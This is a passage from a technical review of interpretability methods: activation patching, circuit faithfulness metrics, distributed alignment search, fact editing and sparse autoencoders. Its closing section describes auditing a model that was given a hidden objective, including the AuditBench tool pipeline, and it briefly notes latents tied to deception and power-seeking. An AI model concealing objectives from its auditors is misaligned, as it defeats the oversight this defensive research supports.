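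Patching several layers at once tends to exaggerate how concentrated a computation is. In the setting that Meng and colleagues used, restoring three, five or ten neighbouring MLP layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may compute something jointly, or restoring them all may stop corrupted information from passing between them. Such a peak should be attributed to the whole group of layers rather than the middle one, so single layers are worth patching first.

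The score of a finished circuit depends on similar choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six of them:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, single connections or entire paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to remove information from the clean run or restore it in the corrupted run
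- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

One paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices about how to test a circuit. It then varied the tests for three published circuits, including the IOI circuit, and found that seemingly insignificant changes greatly affected the faithfulness scores.

In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues described routes between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. This leaves every head in the circuit connected to all later components, including along routes that their account does not mention. A circuit can therefore pass the test even if some of the claimed routes are wrong. Ablating every connection outside the circuit is a stricter test. Restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run is less strict, because clean information can also travel along connections outside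 the circuit. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain, though they do not recommend a single correct test. A faithfulness score therefore means little, in their view, unless the researcher states which ablation they used.

### What the contrasting prompts share

Patching misses any component that behaves the same way on both prompts. Mean ablation has the same limit because it removes only the information that varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues regard this limit as an advantage because it separates the task from general grammar.

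The choice of contrast also affects which heads of the IOI circuit appear. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching missed two of the three name movers. When they replaced the first "John" and the "Mary" before it with random names, or added noise to them, almost every combination of methods revealed all three. Their explanation is that the first change traces which name is the indirect object or where it stands, while the other traces the names themselves, whose positions stay fixed. They recommend trying several contrasts. A head that appears with only one contrast is not necessarily a false result, because that contrast may show what kind of information the head handles.

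### Compensation by later layers

A component can also look unimportant because other components take over when a researcher removes it, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It compared two measures of a layer's importance on factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

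The direct effect is what the layer's own output contributes to the logit of the model's preferred answer. McGrath and colleagues calculated it by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to that output. The total effect is the change in the same logit when they replaced the layer's output with its value from another prompt, repeated for 15 other prompts. If later layers compensate,

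$$\text{fall in the logit} = \text{lost direct effect} - \text{extra contribution from later layers}.$$

Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit, and later layers add 1.5 more than usual when that layer is ablated. Ablation then lowers the logit by only 0.5, so the layer appears a quarter as important as its direct effect suggests.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, it should usually be at least as large, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. The two measures also correlated poorly except in late layers. To find out why, they calculated the direct effect of every later layer before and after an ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 greatly increased the direct effect of attention layer 20 but hardly changed those of the other attention layers. Some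 late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot have caused this compensation.

The compensation was only partial on average, so ablation still detected some of the layer's contribution to a normal run but underestimated it. Researchers can look for compensation by comparing a component's direct and total effects, as McGrath and colleagues did. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, they should check whether later components changed their output. A component with a small direct effect may still matter, because it may act entirely through other components. Later work on compensation includes *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

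### One circuit for several mechanisms

Most circuit studies assume that a model processes every example of a task in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object, such as a key or a rose, is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a given box.

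They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch without running it. The algorithm scores every connection on each prompt, averages each connection's scores across prompts, and keeps the top 5%. They scored faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's logit difference and 0 is the logit difference with everything ablated.

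| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the model apparently solves the two tasks differently. The circuit from the mixture works on both, and its scores don't reveal that it combines two mechanisms. Its connections show that the algorithm largely merged the two single-task circuits: 28% occur in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

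A single task can also contain several mechanisms, and a researcher is more likely to mix these by accident than to mix addition and entity binding. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, for instance by adding a third person to the IOI sentence. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

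| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. In one case, Rai and colleagues used questions about the first object in the list to find a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

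The 86 pairs in which only one circuit transferred are ambiguous. One variant's mechanism may contain the other's, or the two mechanisms may be different but overlap. The strongest evidence for separate mechanisms comes from the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the total is weak evidence about tasks in general. On sequence completion, where the model has to continue a repeated sequence, every circuit transferred.

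High average faithfulness can make an explanation look more unified than it is. A researcher can check this by scoring the circuit separately on different kinds of prompts. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their connection scores before averaging, and finding a circuit for each group. The resulting circuits had different patterns of faithfulness, but Rai and colleagues treat the groups only as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ.

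### Directions that open a dormant route

All the patches above replace the whole output of a component. This is too coarse if the model represents features as directions, because one output can contain many features. A researcher can instead patch along a single direction $v$, a vector of length one. If $a$ is the activation in the current run and $a'$ the activation from the other prompt, the patched activation is

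$$a + (v \cdot a' - v \cdot a)\,v.$$

This copies the part of the activation that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), published by Geiger and colleagues in 2023, finds such a direction by training. The researcher first writes a simple causal model of the task. For IOI, it might contain a variable for whether the repeated name comes first or second. The algorithm then adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until patching along it changes the language model's answer the way changing this variable changes the causal model's answer. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of patches after which the language model gives the answer the causal model predicts.

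Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass this test even if the model does not normally use it. Their simplest example is a network with three neurons that outputs its input unchanged:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The signal goes through $h_3$. The neuron $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The neuron $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is always 0. Now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in activations from $x = 5$:

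| Patch | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as the one on $h_3$, although $v$ does not involve $h_3$. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, entirely because of $h_1$. Adding this difference along $v$ raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2 each, and the output neuron doubles $h_2$. Normal inputs do not affect the output by this route. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

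Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same illusion in GPT-2 small. The eighth-layer MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but it contributes little to the IOI circuit. They trained one direction in its neurons and another in the residual stream after that layer, both meant to represent the position of the names. The MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation cannot affect its output. To test for the illusion, they removed the part of the learned direction that lies in these disconnected dimensions. For the residual stream, they removed the part that cannot affect the name movers' queries. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference, where more than 100% means that the model tends to give the wrong name the higher logit.

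| Location | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation does not have the intended effect at all. The residual-stream direction passes both checks, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS can therefore find a direction the model really uses. The residual stream is less prone to the illusion because it carries everything that earlier layers pass on at this position.

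Wu, Geiger and other developers of DAS disputed the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they applied the check to $h_3$, the neuron that carries the signal in the small network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the network's own route would count as an illusion by this check.

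The same calculation gives 2.6 for the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the check does no better there. If each remainder is first rescaled to length one, the output is 5 for both directions. The two values match because only one direction in the hidden layer can affect the network's single output, and every remainder points along it. The check therefore cannot distinguish a normal route from a dormant one in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the architecture.

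Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction counts as a finding, because patching it changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. They point out that roughly halving the logit difference could lower the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, which would not change the model's behaviour. But on the IOI task the model starts out far more confident, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer, even if it rarely changes the answer.

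The two groups agree on where the model represents the position of the names. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. When they trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, accuracy was 0% for every head. Even heads 8.6 and 8.10 together reached less than 20%. Searching for one direction in one head at a time would therefore have missed a signal that several heads carry together.

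Later work examines the objective that DAS optimises rather than this one MLP. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare patching each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction.

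Their example has two dimensions. Suppose the change of prompt alters an activation by $\delta = (1, 0)$, and the answer's score has the gradient $g = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole activation changes the score by $g \cdot \delta = 1$. Patching along a direction $d$ changes it by

$$(g \cdot d)(d \cdot \delta).$$

Patching along the direction halfway between $g$ and $\delta$ has an effect of 1.207. Patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, and the two add up to 1, the effect of the whole patch. The first effect is larger than 1 because the patch raises the activation's second coordinate by 0.354, which the change of prompt doesn't do, and not because it isolates the relevant information more cleanly. If the gradient is $(0, 1)$ instead, the whole patch has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between the gradient and $\delta$ has an effect of 0.5. The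 same thing happens in the three-neuron network.

DAS usually trains its direction with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training tends to find directions that exaggerate the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 90 tasks in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation is equivalent to changing the entire prompt, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole patch in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole patch, depending on the model. When they trained the directions to match the whole patch's effect instead of maximising the change, the median deviation from that effect was 3.0%.

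In six models with up to a billion parameters, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it had an effect even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or when another part of the sentence was also patched. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the prompt. Dormant routes are therefore easy to find with DAS, but a typical one matters less than the example in GPT-2's MLP.

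Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether to call such a route an illusion. Their comparison separates where an intervention can change the answer from where the network normally transmits the information, two questions that the dispute had confused. Even in the successful GPT-2 case, patching the residual-stream direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole activation lowered it by 123.6%, so the direction has a larger effect than the model's own signal at that point. A researcher who reports the effect of a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of the whole activation.

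### Locating a fact and editing it

Editing a model can seem to confirm that a researcher has found the right place. Meng and colleagues concluded from their patching experiments in 2022 that GPT models recall facts in early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. They then changed individual facts by editing the second matrix $W$ of such a layer:

$$W' = W + ab^\top, \qquad W'k = u.$$

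Here $k$ represents the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, in the layer's neurons, and $u$ is an output that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Rome". The vectors $a$ and $b$ are chosen to change the model's other outputs as little as possible.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues questioned whether a successful edit confirms a patching result. A successful edit does not show that editing works better where the patch effect is larger, that the edit has to be made there, or that no other place would be better. Makelov and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues found that the edits also work in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. The patching result was therefore a poor guide to where to edit.

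Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They showed that an edit of this kind often has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the MLP's neurons. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working, with every score below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. So an edit can create a new route from the subject to the answer, whether or not the layer previously took part in recalling the fact. They also cite studies in which changing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it. For instance, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy.

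The original localisation is also less certain now. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL after replacing the subject of each prompt with another. Patching the subject's last token had 4.33 times the effect of patching its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. Neither this result nor the editing experiments rule out that middle MLP layers help recall facts. To use a successful edit as evidence for a location, a researcher would have to show that the same edit works less well in other layers.

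## Finding features without a hypothesis

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text before investigating any particular behaviour. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) demonstrated this on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

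### Activations, site and width

The first step is to run the model on a large and varied body of text and store its activations. Bricken and colleagues used 40 million passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and kept the MLP activations at 250 tokens of each passage. They shuffled the 10 billion vectors so that every training batch mixed many passages.

The researcher has to decide which activations to store, because a dictionary describes only the part of the model it was trained on. Bricken and colleagues used the neuron activations from their model's only MLP. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The stream also has fewer dimensions than an MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute.

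The other choices are the dictionary's width (its number of latents) and how strongly to penalise using many latents at once. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation $a$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary with $m$ latents, the autoencoder computes

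$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat a = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i.$$

The first formula is the encoder. It subtracts a learned vector $b_d$, which starts out near the middle of the training activations, and projects the result onto $m$ learned directions, the rows of $W_e$. It then adds the bias $b_e$, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. This gives $f_i$, the strength of latent $i$. The second formula is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of the dictionary's directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its latent's strength.

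Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active. Training could make this penalty negligible by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ very long, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each $d_i$ at one. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary but, for the same reason, multiplied each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its direction.

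Neither term of the loss measures whether a latent means anything. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) calls the objective a substitute for the real goal, since nobody knows the true features in advance. The loss also doesn't depend on what the rest of the model does with the activation, so Bricken and colleagues could treat a latent's effect on the output as independent evidence for its apparent meaning when the two matched.

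### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows what the penalty does. Suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, with the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If only feature 3 is present, with strength 1, the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Many combinations of the three directions add up to this vector. With $b_d = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss for some of them is:

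| $f_1, f_2, f_3$ | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.8, 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0, 0.9 | (0.54, 0.72) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The first three rows all reconstruct the activation perfectly, so reconstruction alone doesn't distinguish between them. The penalty favours using latent 3 by itself, because going straight to a point is shorter than going along one axis and then the other.

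The penalty also influences which directions the autoencoder learns. In this example, two latents along the axes could rebuild every activation without the third direction. But if the three features occur equally often, always alone and with strength 1, the average total strength is (1 + 1 + 1.4) / 3 = 1.13 with the two axis latents and only 1 with latents along the three true directions. The lower penalty pushes training toward learning the third direction.

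As with the pentagon, two features that occur together can look like a third. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, the penalty again favours latent 3, which is now the wrong answer. The penalty can also distort a feature's strength. In the last row of the table, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.9, although the true strength is 1, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises.

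The encoder has to find these strengths in one step. For latent 1, the row (1, −0.75) with no bias gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other two. This row is tilted away from the latent's dictionary direction, (1, 0), so that the latent doesn't respond to feature 3. Bricken and colleagues saw similar tilts between latents with closely related directions, which is why they let the encoder and decoder have separate weights. For latent 3, the row (2.5, 2.5) with a bias of −2.5 gives the right values at strength 1. At strength 2 it gives 4.5 instead of 2, and no row and bias can give the right values at both strengths while ignoring features 1 and 2.

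A slower algorithm that searched for the best combination of features for each activation would avoid some of these errors. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method partly for its speed and partly because a more powerful algorithm might extract information that the model itself cannot access. The encoder resembles one of the model's own MLP layers, so it can extract roughly the same information from an activation as the model could.

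### Training and checking the reconstruction

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder on batches of 8,192 activations for a million steps. During training, some latents stop responding to anything. At four points in the first 100,000 steps, the researchers gave each latent that had been inactive for 12,500 steps a new direction, copied from an activation the autoencoder rebuilt badly. They also made the new encoder weights small, so that a restarted latent would respond weakly at first and disturb the others little.

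Dead latents were a larger problem in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million working latents of its 34 million.

There are several ways to check the reconstruction. In each of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was therefore reconstruction error. A second check replaces the activation with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text:

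$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.21 and 4.0, the score is 0.79, or 79%. Bricken and colleagues measured 79% for their main dictionary, which had 4,096 latents, and 94.5% for one with 131,072 latents and a low penalty.

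They think such percentages are overestimates, because setting an MLP to zero may be an especially bad baseline that makes anything look good by comparison. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a much smaller MLP. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so recovering the last few per cent of the loss may take far more latents than recovering the first few.

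### What the variants change

Most variants of the sparse autoencoder replace the ReLU or the penalty. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies and compare the main designs. Suppose that four latents have the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 before the final step of the encoder:

| Final step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
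| ReLU | Set negative values to zero | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.2 | Set values below the threshold to zero | 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| TopK, $K = 1$ | Keep only the $K$ largest values | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 |

With a ReLU, only the L1 penalty keeps the number of active latents low, and it shrinks strong activations as well as removing weak ones. JumpReLU instead learns a threshold for each latent, so it can remove weak activations without reducing strong ones. Gated autoencoders address the same problem by calculating which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate.

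TopK needs no sparsity penalty because the researcher sets the number of active latents directly. However, that number is the same for every token, even if some tokens need more latents than others. BatchTopK sets a total for a whole batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token.

None of these is best by every measure. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK gives better reconstructions than TopK, but that its results against JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B are mixed when measured by how well the model still predicts text. In an experiment they describe on artificial data with 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with $K = 20$ but 23.4% with $K = 50$. A poor choice of $K$ would be hard to notice on a real model, where nobody knows the right value.

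Transcoders change what the latents have to predict. A sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP's output describes what the layer added to the residual stream, but not how the layer calculated it. In a transcoder, the encoder reads the MLP's input and the decoder predicts its output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(r) - \hat m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where $r$ is the MLP's input and $\hat m$ the prediction. Each latent then links a pattern in the input to a contribution to the output, so the latents as a group imitate the layer's computation.

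### Naming the latents

After training, a latent is only a number and a direction, so someone or something has to describe what it represents. A dictionary has too many latents for people to read through, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 a set of 49 short excerpts for each latent, with the latent's activation strength marked on every token. Ten excerpts came from the latent's strongest activations, 24 from weaker levels and five from random text. The other ten contained tokens that strongly activate the latent, but in different contexts. The weaker levels matter because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when only their strongest activations are examined.

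To score a description, they started a new conversation and gave Claude the description and 60 new excerpts of nine tokens each. Claude had to predict how strongly the latent was active on each of the 540 tokens without seeing the true values, and the score was the rank correlation between its predictions and those values. Half of the excerpts came from text on which the latent was active. Most latents are active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so with only random text, a description could score well if Claude predicted zero for nearly every token.

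Latents scored clearly better than neurons on the automatic test. A member of the team also rated both by hand without knowing which was which. The median rating out of 14 was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he could not guess what a typical neuron represented. But a high score does not show that the trained model uses the property described, since latents from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had an even higher median score on the automatic test.

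A description can also be used to predict how a latent affects the output. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that is active on "the" in mathematical text and makes words like "denominator" more likely to come next. When Claude used descriptions to judge whether a latent or neuron should promote a given token, it was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

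Templeton and colleagues used a simpler test for specificity. Claude 3 Opus rated how well a latent's description matched text on which the latent was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They collected about 1,000 ratings for each of a few latents chosen because they were easy to describe. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent were almost all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. The test uses only text on which the latent is active, so it cannot reveal references to the bridge that the latent misses.

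Makelov, Lange and Nanda combine the two kinds of error. The precision $P$ of a description is the share of the latent's active cases that fit the description, and the recall $R$ is the share of all fitting cases on which the latent is active. Their score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script with a precision of 81%, although only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script. Its precision was 98% when it was strongly active and 25% when barely active. If it were active on half of the Arabic-script tokens, its $F_1$ would be 0.62. Some of the Arabic text it missed, such as the prefix "al-", activated a different latent.

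Held-out text is a weak test of a description if it contains nothing similar to the property described. Almost any description of the Golden Gate Bridge latent would distinguish text that activates it from a recipe. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend hard negatives, which here would be texts about other suspension bridges or San Francisco. They also recommend checking whether the same description fits unrelated latents equally well.

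### Properties nobody thought to contrast

Bricken and colleagues found some latents for properties they had not been looking for. One such property was base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and looks like gibberish to a human reader. The smallest dictionary had one base64 latent, and the dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, including one that responded mainly to letters and another that responded mainly to digits. The digit latent promoted digits less strongly as the next token, apparently because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into a single token.

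The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When they decoded the strings on which each latent was most active, only the third latent's strings contained readable text. The model therefore distinguishes base64 that encodes text from other base64. Activation patching could have revealed this difference, but only to someone who had already thought to compare the two kinds of string.

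Other surprising features mainly reflect the training data. One latent responds to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predicts the full stop after it. It is active on 0.02% of tokens, which shows how much scientific writing the Pile contains.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether the model uses a latent by altering that latent. Removing the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also fixed the Arabic latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers. They found that the model's output in experiments like this matched the latents' descriptions.

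In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for transport infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Many latents respond to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Others respond both to code with security flaws and to general discussions of such flaws. Still others relate to deception, flattery and seeking power, and altering them changed what the model wrote. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of these latents, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

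### Known and unknown concepts

Learned dictionaries have often done worse than simpler methods at practical tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) discuss two large comparisons in *Position*. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 concept-detection tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used latents from Gemma-2-9B did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods beat a sparse autoencoder at detecting 500 concepts, and that both prompting and fine-tuning beat it at making a model write about a given concept. Partly in response to such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

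Peng and colleagues argue that these tasks do not test what the method is good at, because the researcher already knows the concept in each of them. A reconstruction cannot contain more information about the concept than the original activation, and a model trained to follow instructions can simply be told what to write about. But none of the simpler methods produces a list of candidate concepts for a researcher who does not know which one matters. That concept may be a familiar one that the researcher could not have named as the answer beforehand.

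A latent's reliability also matters less for discovery than for detection. A latent for surprise that is inactive on a third of surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to the hypothesis that surprise affects how many people click on a headline. The researcher can then test this by labelling the headlines for surprise without using the latent.

Movva and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on embeddings of texts such as headlines and speeches in Congress, selected the latents that predicted an outcome, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than methods without an autoencoder did, and human raters found them more helpful. These results are evidence that autoencoders help find patterns in texts, but they don't show that autoencoders reveal how a model computes its answers.

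Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active. This suggested that the model had chosen a possible ending in advance, and the researchers confirmed it with interventions. They also found that when the model added 36 and 59, one active latent represented a final digit of 5 and another represented adding numbers near 40 and 50, and the two latents together give the answer, 95.

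Someone who suspected that the model plans its rhymes could have patched the activations at the end of the first line with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This might have shown that the position affects the last word of the second line, but it would not by itself have shown that the activation there contained a specific candidate, "rabbit". The latent would also have been much weaker evidence of planning if it had been less precise and responded to all animals.

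Peng and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may consider known concepts more important, for example when they want to control a model. They do not claim that dictionaries are useless for such tasks, and they cite some newer positive results. Their argument also leaves a gap in discovery, because checking a candidate can show that it is wrong but cannot reveal a concept for which the dictionary has no usable latent. An empty search is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

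### Comparing and auditing models

The same approach can compare two models or examine their training data. Tjuatja and Neubig, cited by Peng and colleagues, selected latents that distinguished the outputs of two versions of the open model OLMo 2. They found that the larger version was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Movva and colleagues looked for latents that predicted which of two chatbot responses people had preferred in data collected for training. Toxic responses won surprisingly often, and responses that emphasised environmental sustainability tended to lose.

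A researcher can also compare the models' activations directly with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for both models but gives each latent a separate direction in each model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) explains that a latent whose direction is long in one model and very short in the other may represent something that only the first model has. Researchers then test this by altering the latent, and they check that the difference is not an artefact of training the dictionary.

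A safety auditor may suspect that a model has a hidden objective without knowing what it is, and so cannot write contrasting prompts to test for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues studied this situation by giving a model a hidden objective and checking auditors' conclusions against it. The auditors could question the model, analyse data and use sparse autoencoders. When auditors combine these methods, a correct conclusion does not show that the autoencoder was necessary.

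*AuditBench* (2026) separates the methods by giving an AI agent a standard set of tools and then adding others, one of which uses a sparse autoencoder. This tool runs the model being investigated on 50 fixed prompts and records the activations at layer 50. It looks up the latents in a dictionary that the company Goodfire trained for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and keeps the 50 strongest at each token. A smaller language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then removes latents whose descriptions concern only syntax or other low-level properties, as well as token positions where the active latents do not form a coherent group.

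The agent receives the remaining descriptions without first guessing the hidden behaviour. But the tool can miss the behaviour if the 50 prompts do not trigger it, if the dictionary has no latent for something the model learned in later training, or if the description of the relevant latent is wrong. The filters could also remove a real clue, because a latent that does not fit with the others at its position may be the one an auditor most needs to see.

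## How learned features can mislead

### What the reconstruction leaves out

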